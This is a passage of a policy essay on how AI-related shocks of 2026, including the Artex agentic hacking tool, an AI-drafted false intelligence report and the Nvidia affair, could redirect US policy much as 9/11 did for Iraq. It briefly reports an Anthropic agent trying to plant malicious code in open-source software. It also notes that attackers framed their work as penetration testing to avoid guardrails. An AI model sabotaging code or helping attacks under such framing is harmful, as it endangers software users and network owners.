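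The journalist Dylan Matthews thought that critics of the war had taken its logic too literally. They kept pointing out that Iraq was not behind the attacks, when they should have asked which faction the attacks strengthened. His AI example was DeepSeek, a Chinese company that alarmed American officials and investors in January 2025 with an excellent model trained on relatively little computing power. Many people argued, with good reason, that this made computing power more valuable and export controls on chips more important. Matthews suspected that it still helped opponents of the controls, including Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, because it made the existing controls look ineffective. This is one observer's guess, and influence in Washington is hard to measure, but if he is right, the shock weakened the case for a policy that it logically seemed to support.

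Another LessWrong reader doubted that an AI disaster would carry the same moral weight as the 11 September attacks, after which people who opposed the war risked seeming indifferent to murder. An AI failure might look more like the collapse of a motorway bridge in Italy in 2018, which drew a lot of blame but had no evil enemy behind it. The incidents of summer 2026 partly fit this description. In the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), a veteran of counterterrorism and cyberdefence describes advanced AI systems doing things their developers had not intended, including an agent made by the American company Anthropic that tried to plant malicious code in open-source software. He applies the 9/11 Commission's phrase "failure of imagination" to such warnings. Such an accident would be hard to turn against a foreign rival, though an attack would be much easier. The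 analogy with Iraq therefore depends heavily on whether there is somebody to accuse.

### Other work on policy after an AI disaster

Manheim was right that researchers had done little. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from May 2025, lists among its open questions what a suitable emergency plan would be and what past warning shots reveal about "what leads to effective change". *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) still treats emergency plans, including plans for geopolitical instability, as work to be done. The Iraq case supports its further point that legal and institutional checks on a government's use of AI can take years to set up, and so would come too late if the work began only after the need was obvious.

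The most detailed study of past crises is *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), from Chatham House, a policy institute in London. It used published research and expert interviews to compare responses to the 2007–2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and the Covid-19 pandemic. It found that a crisis was most likely to produce lasting international cooperation when nobody could deny the problem, the harm fell on all the major powers alike, people already trusted the relevant technical experts, and governments had existing channels for working together. The financial crisis met these conditions. Covid-19 did not, because governments argued about where the virus came from and blamed one another.

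Three cases cannot prove much, particularly when the researchers already knew how each had ended. But one of the cases was a clear failure, and the researchers' explanation for it is plausible. By their standards, a crisis that one government blames on another is about the worst starting point for cooperation. They recommend preparing treaties that governments could adopt quickly, and they cite the 2016 agreement to phase down certain refrigerant gases, which drew on an American draft written years earlier. They also want officials to be ready to explain a crisis without panicking or blaming the wrong party. The Iraq campaign shows that this is at least as necessary as a draft treaty.

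*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a mathematical reason for pessimism. It models two sides racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most of what people can. Each side compares the value of leading with the value of following. A disaster would hurt both sides whoever caused it, so the harm is part of both values and cancels out when they are compared.

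In a simplified version, the winner gets a prize worth V, the loser gets nothing, and a disaster costs each side D. One side thinks its own AI would be safe with probability p and its rival's with probability q. To that side, leading is worth pV − (1 − p)D and following is worth −(1 − q)D, so the advantage of leading is pV + (p − q)D. If p and q are equal, the second term is zero, and a warning shot that makes D look larger doesn't change that advantage. If a government thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's, p is greater than q, and a greater fear of disaster makes leading more attractive.

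This applies especially to a crisis blamed on a rival, because the blame would itself lower an American official's estimate of q. At least one past shock worked roughly this way. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, the United States sped up its own research. But the paper's result depends on the winner taking nearly everything. According to the paper, a severe enough shock could also change the race if it led governments to make developers liable for the harm they cause.

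### How the situation differs from 2001

In 2002 the government held nearly all the evidence about Iraq and decided how much to release, whereas private companies would hold much of the evidence in an AI crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that companies control most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail, and that governments often lack the staff, computing power and legal authority to check it. This could act as a safeguard, because a company could use its own records to contradict a president, which nobody outside government could do about Curveball.

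But companies have interests too. A firm whose system let the attackers in would rather blame a skilled foreign government than admit it had missed a software update. One of Shlegeris's readers complained that his account of Iraq left out oil. In an AI crisis, some of the firms holding the evidence might also sell chips, run data centres or supply the armed forces.

In 2001 it took only hours to find out who had carried out the attacks. Cyberattacks usually take longer to trace, because attackers work through other people's computers and can imitate one another's methods. In May 2017 the WannaCry program infected more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries within a day, locked their files and demanded payment. Governments formally blamed a group linked to North Korea only later. The Artex hacks of 2026, which American officials attribute to China, have raised the same problem. *Warning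 shots for AI existential risk* notes that with a pandemic, investigators might not even be able to tell whether AI had played a part.

Early and accurate attribution of the 2001 attacks did not stop advocates of war from redirecting the response toward Iraq. Slow attribution creates a different risk, because the opportunity to change policy may close before investigators finish, and officials who want to use it will have to act on a probable culprit. Advocates would also have an easier case to make than in 2002, when they had to connect an attack by one enemy to a war against another. After a cyberattack, they would only need to settle on the most likely suspect.

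Unlike Saddam's Iraq, China has hundreds of nuclear warheads and is one of America's largest trading partners, so an invasion is out of the question. As with Saudi Arabia in 2001, this limits what officials can propose. They would be more likely to consider chip controls, subsidies for data centres or spending on military AI. These would kill far fewer people than a war, but for that reason they may also attract less scrutiny. China could also retaliate by withholding goods that American industry needs.

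Finally, some of these measures might help, whereas removing Saddam could do almost nothing about a plot in which he had no part. If China had carried out an AI attack, limiting its supply of AI chips might make another one harder. In that case, officials could accuse the right government and still redirect the response by choosing a remedy that had little to do with how the attack worked.

### A worked scenario

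In an invented example, attackers use AI agents to break into the payment systems of several American hospital groups through a flaw in widely used software. Officials conclude with 70 percent confidence that Country X is responsible, and they propose tighter limits on the advanced chips it can buy.

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that, if X did it, such limits would have affected the means it used. The figure is low because X might have used chips it already owned, rented computing power abroad, or run a model that needed few chips. If someone else did it, limits on X would have made no difference. The probability that the measure addresses the cause of the attack is therefore 0.7 × 0.2, or 14 percent.

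The benefit of repairing the software does not depend on attributing the attack correctly. If the repair had a 60 percent chance of keeping the attackers out, that chance would be the same whether they worked for X, another government or a criminal gang. WannaCry, for example, spread through a flaw for which Microsoft had issued a repair two months earlier. Many organisations, including parts of Britain's National Health Service, had not installed the repair, and the attack cost the health service £92 million. The repair would have worked just as well against any other attacker using the same flaw.

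A company can also restrict access to a model that is causing harm, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes. Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people in February 2024 after a much smaller problem. Restricting access would not work against a model that attackers had already downloaded.

If officials became 95 percent sure that X was responsible, the figure for the chip limits would rise only from 14 to 19 percent. Learning how X carried out the attack could matter far more. If investigators found that X had relied on recently imported chips, the limits would probably have hindered it, so the 20 percent might become 80 and the total would be 0.7 × 0.8 = 56 percent. Public argument after an attack tends to concentrate on who did it, but in this example the connection between the attack and the remedy is more doubtful.

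Supporters of the limits can reasonably reply that the next attackers will probably exploit some other flaw, so a repair may prevent only a repeat of the same attack. If a quarter of future attacks used this flaw, the repair would stop 0.25 × 0.6 = 15 percent of them, only slightly more than 14 percent. But the 14 percent concerns the attack that has already happened, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. For a fair comparison, supporters would need to estimate how many future attacks would come from X and how many of those would depend on restricted chips. The result might favour their policy, but they could have made much the same estimate a week before the attack, and a single attack should change it only a little.

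They might also say that 14 percent is enough, much as Wolfowitz did about a 10 percent chance of Saddam's guilt. A small chance of preventing a terrible harm can justify a measure with few downsides. But the same reasoning supports many other measures, so officials have to compare their downsides, including retaliation by X. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) expects that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life and argues for investing in resilience. If this is right, measures that work against many kinds of attacker deserve more weight than they usually get in the weeks after an attack.

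### Questions for judging a response

The scenario suggests several questions to ask about any measure proposed after a crisis. The table applies them to the invasion of Iraq, the 2001 reform of airport screening, and the invented chip limits.

| Question | Invading Iraq | Better airport screening | Chip limits on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did anyone want it before the crisis, and why? | Many wanted Saddam removed, for other reasons, but hardly anyone had proposed an invasion | Yes, to stop attacks on aircraft | Suppose officials already wanted them, to keep a lead in AI |
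| How would it have interfered with this attack? | In no way that anyone could show | By finding the hijackers' knives | Possibly by reducing X's computing power, with a probability of 14 percent |
| Does it help if the attribution is wrong? | Nobody had good evidence against Iraq in the first place | Yes | No, as far as this attack is concerned |
| What finding would make its supporters drop it? | Wolfowitz's reasons changed but his recommendation did not | Evidence that the hijackers had not passed through screening | Evidence that the attackers needed no restricted chips |

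The second question should count for most, because a proposal's age does not show whether it would work. Advocates should be asked for a rough probability and the evidence behind each step. Someone with access to the companies' records and no commercial interest in the result should then check the answer.

Asking supporters what they would accept as disproof is useful mainly if they answer early. Officials who promise in the first week to drop the limits if investigators clear X can be held to it. A law could do the same by making the limits expire unless Congress renewed them after the investigation. The authorization for the Iraq War had no such expiry date, so Congress had no set occasion to reconsider the war when the inspectors found nothing.

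A proportionate response can be large. If the attackers had depended on newly imported chips, strict limits on X would be reasonable even at considerable cost. The same questions apply to people who want to slow AI down. Someone who used the hospital attack to demand a halt to training larger models would have to explain how the halt would have stopped attackers who used an existing model.

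## The Artex hacks of 2026 and the evidence against China

In the autumn of 2026 American officials faced a real series of AI-assisted break-ins, and by December some of them were telling reporters that hackers linked to China had probably got into government systems. The attackers had used Artex, a tool that a Chinese engineer had released for free that summer. In public debate, people soon confused four separate questions: what nationality the tool's author was, where the AI models that attackers connected to it came from, who some of its users were, and whether Beijing had ordered the breaches.

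### Artex and the autumn of 2026

Artex is a framework for penetration testing, in which specialists attack a network with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses before someone else does. The user types a goal in ordinary language, and a group of AI agents plans the steps and carries them out with little further help. Artex has no AI model of its own, so the user has to connect it to one from another developer.

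Someone using the name Autumn-27 published Artex on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) dates the release to July, while *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) dates it to August. The FBI dates the first malicious use to August at the latest. On 8 October, after reports of abuse, Autumn-27 condemned the misuse, denied any part in it and withdrew the code. By then other people had copied the project more than 12,000 times, according to a count by the security firm Datadog cited in *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (Freedom Bunker, 2026). The copies and a commercial edition stayed in circulation.

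A week later, news broke of an attack on ConnectWise, an American firm whose software other companies use to manage their clients' computers. On 21 October Microsoft blamed the attack on a Chinese-aligned group. On 13 November the FBI issued a public alert about Artex, warning that some intruders had gone from choosing a target to holding high-level access in under three hours. Reports of a breach at the CIA followed later that month. On 30 November the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, wrote that it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving tools of this kind at federal, state and local bodies. On 4 December the New York Times reported that officials suspected China-linked hackers of breaking into systems at the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department.

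### The author and the models

Nobody seriously disputes that Artex's developer is Chinese. The Wall Street Journal identified him as Li Puhua, a cybersecurity engineer. Republic World's *China-Aligned Hackers Used AI Tool To Target Over 2,250 Cloud Environments Worldwide* reports that ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, said on 16 October that Artex had begun as a personal project of one of its product leads. Li has denied any role in the attacks. Both ThreatBook and Li had an interest in saying what they did, but no one has published evidence against either statement.

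Li's nationality is weak evidence of who used his software after he published it. Criminals and spies from many countries have for years used Cobalt Strike, a testing tool written by an American, and investigators do not take its use as a sign of American involvement. Artex may have spread faster among Chinese speakers at first, which would make its use a slightly better clue, but by October anyone could have had a copy.

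The evidence about AI models comes from an FBI alert, which said that "Chinese models are most prevalent" on the Artex installations that attackers controlled. DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. The FBI said this was because they were capable, were fairly cheap, and had no observable guardrails when a user presented the work as penetration testing. Installations left open to the internet are the easiest to study, so the finding may describe careless attackers better than careful ones. The security firm Censys had counted more than 1,600 exposed installations by early November. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) points out that this figure does not show how many belonged to criminals.

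The FBI also wrote that Artex works with Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, which are American. In the same passage it listed Grok among "open-source or Chinese-origin models", although Grok comes from Elon Musk's American company xAI. The models therefore don't identify the attackers either, since a thief in Seoul might choose DeepSeek for its price and a Chinese intelligence officer might choose Claude for its ability.

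### Microsoft and the ConnectWise attack

Microsoft attributed the ConnectWise attack to Storm-0940, a group it has tracked since 2021 and calls "China-state aligned". Microsoft said the group had been using Artex against hundreds of organisations since September. *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack, Microsoft says* (2026) reports that Manny Rivelo, the head of ConnectWise, said it "appears" that such a group was responsible. ConnectWise had relied partly on Microsoft's analysis, so the two statements are not independent. The Chinese embassy did not immediately comment, and Beijing regularly denies conducting or condoning such thefts.

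Both companies had reasons to prefer a sophisticated foreign culprit. The attackers had gone through ConnectWise's software to reach customers who used Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft stressed that no flaw in its own systems was to blame. Still, Microsoft can see sign-ins to its services directly, and it had followed this group for five years. The attribution is probably right, though outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

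The phrase "China-state aligned" could describe an intelligence unit, a contractor, or a group that merely works in the state's interest, but the headline of Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026) soon narrowed it to "Chinese State Actor". The reported scale of the attack also grew. According to The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026), Microsoft wrote that Storm-0940 had *attempted* to sign in to more than 2,250 customers' systems, and that most of its targeting had failed. After the FBI's alert, The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reported that the attack "gave access" to more than 2,250. The security firm Huntress identified at least 162 that the attackers had got into. The 2002 White Paper on Iraq also dropped qualifications in a way that enlarged the threat, but journalists working fast can do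 this without any policy in mind.

Other companies also found Chinese users of Artex. CrowdStrike, an American security firm, attributed one campaign to Vapor Panda, which it considers a Chinese espionage group. Published figures for that campaign differ widely. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) reports more than 200 organisations attacked and at least nine compromised, while The Vanguard USA reports about 140 breached in 11 days.

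Amazon set up decoy systems that recorded Artex agents between 3 October and 5 November. It concluded that several groups with links to China were stealing passwords and keys for commercial AI services, then using the stolen access to run more searches. The Vanguard USA reported that Amazon had moderate confidence in the link with China, but IBTimes UK reported that the moderate confidence was about whether the agents were running Artex at all. Amazon could not verify the agents' reported successes on other people's systems.

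Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Amazon each used their own data, and together they make a strong case that some hackers aligned with China used Artex. The companies sell security or cloud services and gain from public alarm about hacking, but that gives them no particular reason to name China. They also found other users. India TV's *CIA, FBI systems allegedly breached by China-linked hackers using AI tool* reports that on 25 November Microsoft listed state-sponsored and criminal groups, including Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked espionage group. The table lists the best-documented users.

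| Users of Artex | Who they are | Targets | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-0940 | "China-state aligned", according to Microsoft | Customers of ConnectWise and other organisations in many industries | The Vanguard USA |
| Vapor Panda | Chinese espionage group, according to CrowdStrike | More than 200 organisations in 14 countries | iAfrica |
| An unnamed attacker | Chinese speaker who also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent | Three South Korean banks, with the loss of data on about 67,000 people | iAfrica |
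| Seven suspects | Alleged gang members whom South Korean police arrested | More than 90 organisations and about 8.2 million records | iAfrica |
| Storm-3358 | Criminal group in Cambodia, according to Microsoft | Banks and other financial firms | Freedom Bunker |

### The breaches at American agencies

The New York Times named three targets: an unclassified system that the CIA and other agencies use to analyse publicly available information, the FBI's National Crime Information Center, and systems at the Agriculture Department. The Agriculture Department breach disrupted payments to farmers, according to Flash.gr's account of the *Times* report. An official told the Associated Press that the CIA breach involved no classified information. Investigators had not established whether the intruders took anything sensitive or mostly probed the networks.

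The newspaper reported that officials had become increasingly confident that hackers affiliated with China were responsible. None of them gave a name or a probability. The CIA declined to comment, the other two agencies did not respond, and neither they nor the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had publicly identified a culprit. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* notes that the FBI's November alert did not connect Artex with these breaches or attribute them to China. CISA's alert named no country. Dozens of outlets then repeated this one newspaper's account of what unnamed officials thought, including Khaleej Times, which ran a Reuters version titled *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026).

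Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy, condemned "politically motivated disinformation" and said that Beijing opposed the use of cybersecurity to smear China. In November Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, said he had received word that the FBI breach was not the work of a foreign adversary. His information was second-hand, but he gave it under his own name. If investigators changed their minds between November and December, McCaul and the officials who spoke to the New York Times may both have described their view accurately at the time. Parts of the government may also have disagreed with each other.

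By December, the use of Artex in all three attacks was weak evidence of Chinese involvement, though Flash.gr called it a significant sign in itself. If one group carried out all three breaches, it probably chose its tool once, so the three uses count as a single clue, like Curveball's repeated reports. If criminals were as likely to use Artex as spies were, the tool would not point to China at all.

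The choice of targets is better evidence. A platform for intelligence analysts is much more useful to a foreign spy than to a thief, although disrupting farm payments looks less like spying. China also has a long record of breaking into American government networks. Specialists told the New York Times that so many intrusions at once seemed unusual, according to Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex*, although it was unclear whether they differed from the opportunistic probing of earlier years. Investigators may well have technical evidence that they have not released.

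The government has been much more explicit about other hacks. In August the Justice Department accused hackers affiliated with the Chinese military and intelligence services of attacking the Senate, hospitals, power companies and military networks. They had allegedly used a Chinese technology company to hide their tracks, and the department seized three internet domains, according to CTV News' *US says Chinese hackers hit hospitals, NASA, Senate and more*. The same month, the FBI, the NSA (which intercepts foreign communications) and the CNMF (a military cyber unit) published a 36-page technical advisory, *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), which security staff could compare with their own records. By early December nobody had published anything like it on the three agency breaches. That doesn't show that the suspicion was wrong, because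 such work takes time and agencies sometimes hold back to protect their sources.

None of this shows that the Chinese state ordered the breaches. The officials who spoke to the New York Times described the hackers as linked to or affiliated with China, and no official had publicly offered evidence that Beijing instructed them. The August case shows why it is hard to tell whether such hackers are acting on state orders, since private companies in China can work alongside its intelligence services.

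President Donald Trump was not promoting the accusation either. "We spy on China, they spy on us," he told Fox News, adding that he thought the United States did it better. In 2002 Bush was the main advocate of the case against Iraq, and officials who doubted it had to work against the White House. In December 2026 the pressure on anyone investigating the breaches was less obvious, and some of it may have been pressure to play them down.

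### Bessent on Chinese models

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Chinese AI more often than any other senior official, and his claims broadened over four months. On 21 July he told Fox Business that the administration was finding "watermarks of our U.S. large language models" in many Chinese ones. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Eyes Sanctions Over Chinese AI Model 'Theft'* shows that he was talking about distillation, the training of a model on the output of a better one. He called this theft and threatened sanctions, but did not mention hacking.

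On 8 September Bessent told a Breitbart News audience, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", meaning the AI race. The same day the FBI, the NSA and CISA accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, the small units of text that models process, from American models. They said this had potentially happened "with Chinese government awareness". The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*, a Bloomberg report, covers both statements. The agencies gave fairly solid support to Bessent's complaint about copying, but that complaint concerned how Chinese companies had built their models and had no bearing on who was breaking into networks.

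Bessent made the hacking claim on 12 November, in a speech at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington. In mid-October someone had taken over refrigeration controls at about 700 French shops and spoiled the food. Bessent put the number of shops at 150 and said, "That was a Chinese model." He then described it as "the Iranians using a Chinese model", according to Bloomberg's account in The Straits Times, *Bessent ties attacks on French fridges to Chinese AI model*.

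France's cybersecurity agency had blamed Iranian military hackers three days earlier. KJZZ's *Iran denies it was behind cyber fridge attacks targeting France* (2026) describes the agency's evidence, which consisted of the internet infrastructure the hackers used, a connection with a propaganda outlet, and traces of Farsi. These clues point to Iran, which denies the accusation, but they don't identify an AI model. Bessent offered no evidence that the hackers had used a Chinese one. A professor quoted in Global Times' *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI* made this objection and said the claim could become a pretext for suppressing Chinese AI. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in saying so, but the objection is correct. Bessent may have seen secret intelligence, and Iranian hackers may well have used a cheap Chinese model, but nobody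 outside the government could check.

Bessent made his strongest claim on 20 November, when he told CNBC's *Squawk on the Street* that any AI-based attack seen today originates in Chinese models and that the best defence was to keep American laboratories in the lead, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*. He had already been arguing for that lead in September, before either the French attacks or the ConnectWise case. But he was also running talks on AI with Beijing, and he told CNBC that he wanted to reduce risks without breaking ties, so his remarks were not simply a campaign for confrontation.

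A week before that interview, the FBI had published a much narrower finding, that Chinese models were the most common among users of one tool on the installations the FBI knew of. It also named two American companies whose models the tool could use. Bessent changed "most" to "any" and extended a finding about one tool to every attack.

Known cases contradict him. In November 2025 Anthropic reported with "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code in a large cyberattack, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*. The attacker who stole customer data from the South Korean banks used Claude Code alongside Artex. The AI agent that tried to plant malicious code in open-source software in the summer of 2026 also came from Anthropic.

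A more modest version of Bessent's argument is sound. Companies such as Anthropic run their models on their own computers, so they can watch for abuse and cut off an attacker, which they cannot do once someone has downloaded a model. Many Chinese models are free to download, and the FBI found that DeepSeek's raised no visible objection to work described as testing. These are good reasons to worry about the models, whoever is using them, but they are not evidence of who attacked the CIA.

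In 2002 the public could not compare Cheney's statements on Iraq with the agencies' dissents, because the dissents were secret. In November 2026 anyone could read the FBI's alert and see within a few minutes how it differed from what Bessent had said.

### The Chinese ship

Bessent told CNBC that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had agreed that people must take part in important military decisions involving AI. An incident that spring, during the war with Iran, suggests how much could still go wrong. On 18 September CNN reported that the American military had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report written with the help of AI.

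According to CNN's sources, as reported in Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*, an analyst in special operations asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot's answer, which combined public information with secret intercepts, was that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Commanders prepared to put armed troops aboard, and aircraft were already in the air. Officials stopped the operation after they learned that AI had generated the claim, according to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*.

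The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that CNN relied on four anonymous people and that Central Command did not respond. One source called the intelligence report "entirely false", but CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. A source's claim that the affair "almost started a war" is a guess about China's reaction, since Beijing might have answered a boarding with only a furious protest. Still, the basic sequence of events is plausible, and none of the news reports quotes an official denying it.

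This case resembles the intelligence failures of 2002 in two ways. Analysts then already expected to find chemical weapons in Iraq, and they inferred from tanker trucks that Iraq was moving them. In the spring of 2026 the United States was fighting a war over Iran's nuclear programme, so a nuclear cargo on a ship in the region was the kind of thing people were looking for. The report was also polished and looked ordinary, so readers had no reason to suspect that a chatbot had supplied its central claim, much as readers of the estimate on Iraq did not know how much of it rested on Curveball.

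The two cases differ in motive. Nobody has suggested that the analyst or the commanders wanted a quarrel with China, and the false accusation seems to have come from a hurried method. The mistake also surfaced within the operation, while the errors about Iraq's weapons went uncorrected through two years of review and an invasion. But the Artex mistake surfaced very late, and only because someone discovered how the report had been made.

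Analysts can hardly follow the 2007 sourcing rules when a chatbot has mixed intercepts with material from the internet and they cannot tell which part supports the conclusion. Intelligence experts told CNN that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different safety standards, with no common rules for verifying their output. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the department to give all three million of its personnel access to leading American models.

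## Chip controls, data centres and military AI after the shocks of 2026

Chip controls advanced further in late 2026 than any other measure aimed at Chinese AI, helped more by a scandal at Nvidia than by the hacks. Nvidia is the American company that dominates the market for the chips that train and run AI models. Other officials wanted faster permits for data centres or more AI in the armed forces. All these agendas predated the Artex break-ins, so the important questions are how the shocks of 2026 changed their prospects and whether these policies would have helped prevent what went wrong.

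### Four chip bills and a new rule

American law lets the Commerce Department allow or block exports of advanced chips without asking Congress. Lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had helped the company regain access to the Chinese market by December 2025, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). The Gain AI Act would have given American companies first claim on AI chips, but that same year Nvidia, with White House support, got it removed from the annual defence bill. The act's sponsor, the Republican senator Jim Banks, says Nvidia spent $5 million lobbying against it.

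Supporters of tighter controls tried again. In August 2026 AI was one of the main China-related subjects in both chambers' versions of the next defence bill, according to The Star's *China competition looms large in 2027 US defence bill* (2026). By November lawmakers were promoting four chip bills, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The table compares these bills and a Commerce Department rule with what American investigators suspect Megaspeed of doing. Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, bought Nvidia chips and may have diverted them to China. It says its business is lawful.

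| Measure | What it does | Effect on the suspected diversion | Position on 3 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Gives Congress a larger part in reviewing changes to export rules | Little, because it concerns official decisions to loosen the rules | Cleared for the final defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Makes chipmakers track advanced chips and report suspected diversion | Direct, since diversion is the problem it addresses | Cleared for the final defence bill |
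| MATCH Act | Presses allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict chipmaking equipment for China | None | Cleared for the final defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Lets the Commerce Department regulate the renting of chips abroad by Chinese firms | None on smuggled chips | Not among the three cleared |
| Commerce Department rule | Requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore and several other countries | Direct, since most new shipments to a company like Megaspeed would need a licence | In force since 19 November |

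The department issued its rule on 16 November, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), though The Standard gives the 17th. The rule covers Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with separate terms for the United Arab Emirates. It also applies to data centres anywhere in the world that supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule restricts the renting of computing power indirectly, by controlling the supply of chips to data centres, while the Remote Access Security Act would let officials regulate the renting directly.

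Nvidia's accounts suggest why officials cared about renting. In August the company said it earned almost nothing from chip sales to data centres in China. Yet customers headquartered in China brought in $7.9 billion, about 8 percent of its revenue, in the three months to 26 July. Some of the difference presumably came from chips that Chinese companies used in other countries.

Nvidia had warned in July that the Southeast Asia proposal could have "a material impact on our business", so the department had the plan more than three months before the scandal. While closing one route to China, the rule also formally cancelled the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which set a much wider licensing requirement and which Trump's officials had said they would not enforce. The cancellation also ended a control on exporting the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model,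 of the most advanced AI systems.

### How the Nvidia affair revived the bills

On 29 October the New York Times reported that American officials had concluded that Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive, was passing information to Beijing and was close to Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. On 8 November Jensen Huang told his staff that he had been unfaithful to his wife. He resigned on 12 November, but the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied it directly, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

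The day after the resignation, the Republican chairmen of the House committees on China, foreign affairs and intelligence wrote that the affair showed why Congress must pass all four bills at once. *The Financial Times*, whose reporting appears in Hindustan Times' *US lawmakers push tougher AI chip export curbs on China*, found that several of the bills were already moving before the scandal gave them a major push. Emily Kilcrease, a former trade official, also credited the midterm elections, in which Democrats won both chambers, and the approaching defence bill.

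Little of the evidence about smuggling was new. The Justice and Commerce departments had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, and a short seller, an investor who profits when a share price falls, had published a 40-page report on Megaspeed and Nvidia in May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that his department had for months wanted Megaspeed on the entity list, which names firms that American companies need a licence to sell to. The Commerce Department had delayed adding it. In Mazarr's account, the evidence on Iraq had not changed either.

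The scandal mainly weakened Nvidia, which had defeated the last bill. Before Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, the company signalled that it was open to government limits on exports to American adversaries and promised to make some foreign cloud companies use its tracking technology. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, had just agreed to add three of the acts, whose texts had hardly changed, to the defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, reported that he was the last lawmaker whose approval the acts needed.

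This supports Shlegeris's argument that a shock matters because of whom it strengthens. If Matthews was right, the alarm over DeepSeek in January 2025 helped Huang's side in the debate over chips. The affair hurt his side, although one executive's private life has no bearing on how much chip controls slow China down.

The bills were not yet law on 3 December. Congress still had to pass the defence package, as it has every year for half a century, and Trump had to sign it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65 percent chance of passing. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), he said he expected a bargain in which Trump would get Huang back at Nvidia and lawmakers would get more control over the technology.

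### What the intelligence showed about Alice Huang

Nobody has proved that Alice Huang was a spy. China denies it, and Reuters could not reach her. By the time the allegation reached the public, it was stated with more certainty than the intelligence agencies had expressed.

Earlier in 2026 Marco Rubio, Secretary of State and Trump's national security adviser, sent a few senior officials a classified memorandum about her. It indicated that China's Ministry of State Security had recruited her, according to the New York Times, which first reported the document. The Washington Post then reported that the memorandum had put a CIA report in stronger terms than the CIA had used. Hindustan Times' *Marco Rubio's memo presented CIA report on Jensen Huang in stronger terms* (2026) repeated the story, which depended on one unnamed source. Neither document is public, so outsiders cannot compare them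 as the Senate committee compared the Iraq estimate with the White Paper.

Later reporting partly supports the Post's account. Five people told Reuters that the FBI, the CIA and Rubio agreed on the underlying facts but not on their meaning. Reuters' *US officials divided over Chinese spying claims after Jensen Huang's return* reports that the FBI does not think the intelligence shows that Alice Huang is a Chinese intelligence officer or asset. It reports that the CIA does not think the intelligence clearly shows her holding or passing on sensitive national security information, though new evidence might. These were the agencies' views in late November, and the CIA's may have been different when Rubio's memorandum went out.

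Officials disagree partly about what her contact with the ministry proves. CIA analysts thought she was in touch with it because Chinese law obliges citizens to cooperate with the intelligence services. Other officials thought the contact itself suggested that she was helping Beijing. NDTV Profit's *Is The Spy Narrative Falling Apart?* repeats a CNN report that some officials in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence considered the label "Chinese spy" overdone. CNN also reported intercepted messages suggesting that someone close to Huang or Nvidia was a source of information that reached Chinese intelligence. That would be serious if true, but it does not identify her as the source.

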